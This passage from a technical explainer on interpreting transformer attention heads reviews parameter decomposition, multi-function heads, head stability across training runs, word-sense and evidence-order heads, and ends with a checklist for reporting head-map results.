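Sharing may also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, the two layers with the clearest induction heads. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. On a head map, a function shared this way would show up as high values in layers far apart.

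### Parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, break up the model's weights instead of its outputs:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, $W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$, each of which reads one direction $V_c$ and writes one direction $U_c$.
2. Train a second network to estimate how necessary each piece is at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed in full).
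3. Weaken or remove the unnecessary pieces, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do the most damage, and adjust all pieces so that the model's predictions change as little as possible.
4. Penalise the number of necessary pieces and how often each is needed, to keep the description simple.

A layer's query matrix contains the query weights of all its heads, so one piece can span several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and six heads per layer.

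In layer 1 (counting from zero), head 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but other heads also give it a substantial amount. In several heads, one query piece and one key piece, both active on more than 96% of tokens, interact most strongly over short distances. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect on this attention.

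In BERT, by contrast, attention to the previous token looked clearly head-specific, but that result included only heads above a 50% threshold. A similar cut-off here would keep head 1 and exclude the weaker heads that use the same pair of pieces.

The heads don't seem to be copies of each other. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the residual stream directions that each head's value-output part reads from and writes to. The read directions overlapped about as much as they would for random matrices, or slightly less, and the write directions overlapped about as much as random or slightly more. This weakly suggests that the heads attend to the same positions but carry different information from them.

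A shared piece also doesn't prove that the heads depend on each other. If several heads had independent mechanisms that read the same direction, one piece could describe them all more compactly than several could. For a related reason, Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "superposition" for layers where the computations outnumber the heads that share them, rather than applying it to every distributed function.

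The method reproduces the model well when it uses all the pieces, but less well when it uses only those estimated to be necessary. The last column of the table gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Pieces used | Loss on new text | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
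| Only pieces with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The estimates also fail under a thorough search for harmful combinations. Weakening supposedly unnecessary pieces changed the model's predictions by 0.83 in KL divergence, a standard measure of difference, after 20 search steps, and by more than 25 after 160. Some of these pieces therefore matter in combination. The model is also far smaller than current ones.

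### One head with three functions

The reverse problem is a head that has several functions. Luger and colleagues examined an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier research had linked to line width. The head attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model track line length. On ordinary text, it has two other functions. It attends from the second token to the first in years from 1000 to 1999, which the model splits into two tokens, such as "1" and "776". It also attends from later parts of split words to earlier ones, for example from "ability" back to "interpret".

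These could all be one function, such as "attend to the start of the current unit", if the different tokens produced similar internal vectors. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest. They plotted the pairs' query vectors, key vectors and outputs separately in a few dimensions, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In all three plots, line breaks, years and split words formed separate clusters.

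The separation makes it likely that there are three functions but doesn't prove it. Vectors can differ in directions that have no effect on attention, and functions can overlap in the plot but separate in other dimensions. Luger and colleagues therefore use the analysis to form hypotheses. A stronger test would be to build three heads, one for each function, and check whether together they reproduce the original.

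Even then, the description of each function might be incomplete. The researchers tried every year in a fixed sentence and found that the head attends strongly to the "1" only for years up to 1986.

This head isn't necessarily an example of superposition. A neuron outputs a single number, so if it responds to unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. But a head's output has many dimensions, so the head can write information about years in one direction and about line breaks in another. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether later layers can separate the three functions using this head's output alone.

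The same cell would be bright on three head maps, one for each function. Each map could correctly show a head-specific function, but it would be wrong to conclude that the head exists for line breaks. Removing the head to study line width would also disrupt how the model handles years and split words.

### When the head is the right unit

Some functions are concentrated in single heads. In Pythia-160M, L5H0 contributes more than four times as much to induction as any other head. The induction features in Jermyn and colleagues' transcoders rely mainly on known induction heads, even though the method allows any mixture of heads. Parameter decomposition also found a fairly local function, a query piece that directs attention from verbs such as "is" and "seems" back to words such as "it" and "there". Most of its weight is in head 3 of layer 1, with some in head 5 and almost none elsewhere.

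Heads are therefore often useful approximations. About half of the Lorsa units come mainly from one head, although even some induction units, such as the one for "you", do not. We don't know why some functions end up in one head while others spread across several.

The evidence for true superposition in large models is also less settled than the results from these methods may suggest. In 2026, Luger and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the multitoken transcoders, wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM" of a feature spread across several heads. They would like to see a function that is hard to recognise in any one head but clear when several are viewed together.

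### Telling sharing from redundancy

Keeping one head and removing the others distinguishes copies from heads that depend on each other, but it doesn't distinguish superposition from heads that add equal parts of one function. Telling those two apart requires measuring a second function as well.

Take the two-head construction again, with only function 1 active. Head 1 alone writes 0.5 to output 1, but also 0.5 to output 2, so later layers can't tell which function is active. Restoring head 2 raises output 1 to 1 and removes the false signal from output 2. The three explanations predict different results:

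| Explanation | Outputs 1 and 2 with head 1 alone | Outputs 1 and 2 with both heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, each sufficient alone | enough, 0 | more than enough, 0 |
| Equal parts of one function | 0.5, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Superposition | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Researchers can look for a false signal for another function that appears when one head works alone and disappears when its partner is restored. In a real model, they don't know in advance which functions share the heads, so the test must cover many possible outputs. It should also hold later heads fixed so that self-repair can't remove the false signal.

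## Checking the pattern on other prompts, training runs and models

A head map describes one trained model on one set of prompts. In a second training run, a similar pattern often appears at a similar depth, but usually in heads with different numbers. Different heads of the same model can also stand out on the map when the prompts change.

### Matching heads between models

Researchers can compare layers across models by relative depth, $r = l/L$, which is the layer's number divided by the number of layers. Layer 5 of 8 has a relative depth of 0.625, which falls between layers 7 and 8 of a 12-layer model. Head numbers are arbitrary, so researchers have to match heads by behaviour.

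The simplest method, a best-match search, compares one head (the anchor) with every head in the same layer of a second model and keeps the highest similarity. A wider search compares the anchor with the heads in all layers, which shows whether its closest counterpart is in a different layer.

A best-match search can pair two anchor heads with the same head in the second model. For example, if anchor head 1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the second model's two heads, and anchor head 2 has 0.8 and 0.4, the search pairs both with the first head, giving 0.9 and 0.8. In *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, Verma and Elbayad (2024) instead pair the heads one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Here that gives 0.9 and 0.4, which shows that the second model has only one head of this kind. Best-match search can show whether a type of head recurs,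 but not whether the same number of heads does.

### Attention patterns in 1,210 trained models

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues applied best-match search to small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these combine two, four or eight layers with eight or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward networks, and with either Adam or AdamW as the training algorithm. The other two are GPT-2 small with each algorithm. They trained GPT-2 small five times per algorithm and every other configuration 50 times, each time from new random starting weights.

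They measured the similarity of two heads by the cosine similarity of their attention patterns, averaged over a set $\mathcal P$ of 100 prompts. With $N$ training runs, the stability of head $h$ in layer $l$ of the anchor run $m$ is

$$S_{\text{stab}}^{l,h} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal P}\cos\left(A_m^{l,h}(p),\,A_n^{l,h'}(p)\right).$$

Here $A_m^{l,h}(p)$ is the head's attention pattern on prompt $p$, written as one long vector. A stability of 1 means every other run has a head in that layer with the same pattern.

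In the model with eight layers of eight heads and feed-forward networks, trained with Adam, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the end. The least stable layer was generally between layers 4 and 6 in the 8-layer models and between layers 5 and 9 in the 12-layer models (a relative depth of 0.4 to 0.8). In some layers, all heads were about equally stable, while in others stability varied from head to head.

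Searching all layers raised the scores slightly because each head had more candidates to match, but the dip in the middle layers remained. For most heads, the best match was still in the same layer of the other run. Middle-layer heads had their best match in a neighbouring layer more often than early and late heads did.

### What a high stability score can mean

A score of 1.0 in layer 1 doesn't prove that each particular head recurs. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within a single model and found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours more than heads in middle layers do. If all heads in a layer attend alike, each can match any head in that layer of another run, so a high score shows that the layer's behaviour recurs but not that distinct heads do.

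Comparing the best match with the average match in the layer would separate the two cases. If the best match is 0.95, an average of 0.90 suggests a head-agnostic pattern, while an average of 0.30 suggests that a particular head recurs. The study reports neither this comparison nor the best match expected by chance between unrelated heads.

Stability also depends on prompt length, and it fell sharply when the researchers lengthened their prompts from five words to 50. Part of the drop is arithmetic. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads agree there, and that token makes up a smaller share of a longer prompt. A head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token have a cosine similarity of 0.4 on five tokens but only 0.04 on 50. A stability of 0.70 therefore means little without the prompt length.

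The training algorithm matters too. AdamW includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. It made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without feed-forward networks, and hardly changed how well the models predicted text. Layers with large query weights also tended to be less stable. This correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers. (The table also lists correlations of exactly 1 or −1 for two-layer models, but two points always lie on a line.)

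Bali and colleagues conclude that keeping weights small makes circuits more reproducible. But small query weights also weaken query-key matches, which spreads attention more evenly, and heads that attend evenly look alike. AdamW may therefore have made the attention patterns more even instead of making the same specialised heads recur. Comparing the similarity of heads within a layer under both algorithms would test this.

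The residual stream was more stable than the heads in every comparison, which might explain why models with different heads make similar predictions. However, the researchers measured the stream with centered kernel alignment, which checks whether two models find the same prompts similar to each other. A score of 0.9 on that measure doesn't necessarily indicate more stability than a cosine similarity of 0.7 between attention patterns.

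### Unstable heads in later layers

To see whether unstable heads matter, Bali and colleagues zeroed each head of the anchor run in turn and measured the rise in perplexity. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with head stability. They found that the correlations tended to become more negative with depth, and concluded that unstable heads in later layers are more important to the model than stable heads in the same layer.

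The evidence for this is thin. The researchers call the correlations "small and somewhat noisy", and in a layer of eight heads, a correlation is significant at the 0.05 level only beyond about ±0.71. Redundancy could also produce the pattern, because a head with near copies in its layer is easy to match in other runs and does little damage when removed alone. Removing similar heads together would test whether redundancy is the cause.

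### Heads that group by relative depth

Bali and colleagues also placed heads from all configurations on one plane. For each head, they computed the distances between its outputs on different prompts, then put heads with similar patterns of distances near each other. This method works across models of different sizes because it compares heads by these distances rather than by the outputs themselves. Heads at similar relative depths grouped together, even when their models had different numbers of layers.

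The plot supports describing a layer pattern by its relative depth. It doesn't show that the heads in a group have the same function, since heads at one depth read the same residual stream and may inherit its geometry. The stability score doesn't show this either, because it compares where heads attend but not what they write. The models are also small, with at most 124 million parameters.

### Word-sense heads in nine runs of Pythia-14M

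In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) followed one function across training runs, which was working out the meaning of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They scored each head by its attention from the ambiguous word to the cue, the word that settles its meaning. Their smallest model, Pythia-14M, has six layers of four heads. In its main version, L3H2 scored highest at 0.76, which is 3.7 standard deviations above the average head.

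The researchers repeated the measurement at 154 points in the training of nine other versions of Pythia-14M, each with a different random seed. In every run, the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000, and the model's vectors for ambiguous words began to reflect human judgements of their meanings at about the same time.

The location varied more. The head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. If the layer were random, all nine runs would fall within the same two neighbouring layers only about once in 4,000 times, so the approximate depth clearly repeats. But the statement "layer 3 contains the word-sense head" would be wrong for about half of these models.

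Averaging head maps over training runs can therefore create a false band. Suppose that in each run one head, equally likely to be any of the eight in layers 3 and 4, scores 0.76 and the rest score 0.10. The average map will show about 0.18 in all eight cells, which looks like two faint layer bands even though each run had one strong head. Sorting each layer's heads by score before averaging avoids this, as does first matching heads across runs.

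The comparison of seeds covers only attention. In the main version, Rivière and Trott also disabled the query and key weights of L3H1 and L3H2, which reduced the model's ability to distinguish meanings more than disabling two other layer 3 heads did. They did not repeat this test in the nine runs, so the top heads in those runs may not all matter to the same degree.

### The same function in different sentences

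Small changes to the sentences can also change which heads stand out. In the original sentences, the cue always comes directly before the ambiguous word. When Rivière and Trott inserted words between them, as in "friendly sort of lamb", L3H2 attended mainly to "of", while L3H1 still attended to "friendly". L3H2, the brightest head on the original map, was therefore largely tracking position.

The researchers then used other parts of speech as cues, such as the verb in "He swung the bat". In Pythia-14M, largely different heads attended to these cues, most of them in layer 6, and the heads that attended to verbs were almost entirely separate from those that attended to nouns. Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, had a few that attended to the cue in all these versions, including L1H14 and L4H7. However, disabling six such heads in the larger model had an effect about 30 times smaller than disabling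 the two heads in the smaller one, so a head's consistent attention to the cue didn't mean that the model depended on that head.

### Changing the order of the evidence

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) kept a prompt's content and changed only its order. Each prompt for Pythia-410M contains 200 letters, a mix of Bs and Cs, followed by 50 As and a request to answer "various" or "successful", neither of which is correct. The researchers measured how much the gap between the two answers' logits changes when the prompt has 150 Bs instead of 50.

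For each order, they searched for a small set of heads where zeroing the set removes the change and replacing its outputs with averages from prompts with the other count reproduces it. The table lists the heads they selected, numbered from zero.

| Order of the letters | Selected heads | Change removed by zeroing them |
|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | L10H2 | 91% |
| B and C alternate | L10H2, L15H10, L17H3 | 92% |
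| Random | 6 to 8 heads, including the three above | 87% |
| All Cs first | 12 heads, including L15H10 and L17H3 but not L10H2 | 66% |

Random heads from the same layers removed only 2% to 7%, so the layers alone don't explain the result. All the selected heads are in layers 10 to 20 of 24, so the depth is more consistent than the specific heads. Some of that consistency may come from the search, which first ranks heads by their direct contribution to the answer and can therefore rank earlier heads low when they act through later ones.

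Each list is one set of heads that works for its order. Other sets may work too, so a head missing from a list may still matter for that order. Li and colleagues also tested the heads selected for one order on prompts in another. The 12 heads for "all Cs first" don't include L10H2, but they reproduced the change for "all Bs first" almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 out of 1. The heads for random order include L10H2 but scored −0.91 on the same prompts. The score falls when heads overshoot the change, which is small for "all Bs first" (0.24, compared with 1.7 to 3.2 for the other orders), so the additional heads may have pushed the answer too far.

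For the three fixed orders, the search selected the same heads in five repetitions, but the prompts were identical each time, so this doesn't show that the result is stable. In random order, the prompts varied, and the overlap among three of the lists ranged from five of nine heads to six of seven.

The result also depended on the answer words. On average, the heads selected for "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the change when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when the answers were "cat" and "dog".

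Part of the result also held for prompts in ordinary language. Pythia-410M read 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other. Its accuracy was 77%. Zeroing eight heads selected on letter prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered this by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads selected on the reports. Li and colleagues note that the heads used in both tasks may weigh evidence or only help write "yes" or "no".

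The study repeated the letter task in five other models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen3-4B. In all six models, "all Bs first" needed the fewest heads (two in Qwen3-4B, one in each of the others) and "all Cs first" needed the most. Researchers can compare such counts between models without working out which heads correspond, but the counts depend on the thresholds at which the search stops.

### The answer-selection head

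Researchers who test a head only on the task where they found it may give it too narrow a name. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier research had studied on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer and copies its label. When they looked for the head's strongest responses in general text, none of the top examples was a multiple-choice question. The head also responded in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers.

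In every case Luger and colleagues examined, the head's value-output part copied content from the token the head attended to. The query-key part matched features for content the model had marked as relevant with features for being about to produce that content. They therefore describe the head as helping the model repeat relevant context, including multiple-choice answers.

The researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs and got one continuous cloud, unlike the three clusters of the line-width head. They then looked for features that the head's key weights map close to the "correct answer" feature. The features they found also marked relevant content, but in other contexts, and were nearly unrelated to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream. The head therefore treats different kinds of relevance similarly.

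Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single function but "aren't fully convinced". They analysed only a handful of examples in detail and don't have a description precise enough to test on new text. A head map made from multiple-choice questions would highlight the correct cell, but calling the head a "multiple-choice head" would miss most of its use.

### What to report

A report of a layer band or a cluster of heads should state:

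- the score, with its formula and the meaning of zero
- the prompts, including their number, length and wording, and whether the pattern held on other prompts
- which axis shows layers, whether numbering starts at zero, and whether the heads are sorted or share keys and values
- how the scores were scaled, and the range of the colour scale
- the layer share and its chance level for a grid of that size
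- what the shuffling test shuffled, how often, and the resulting $p$-value
- the ablation results for single heads, the whole layer and random heads, on the target task and a control task
- the number of training seeds and models, the relative depth of the pattern in each, and the method used to match heads
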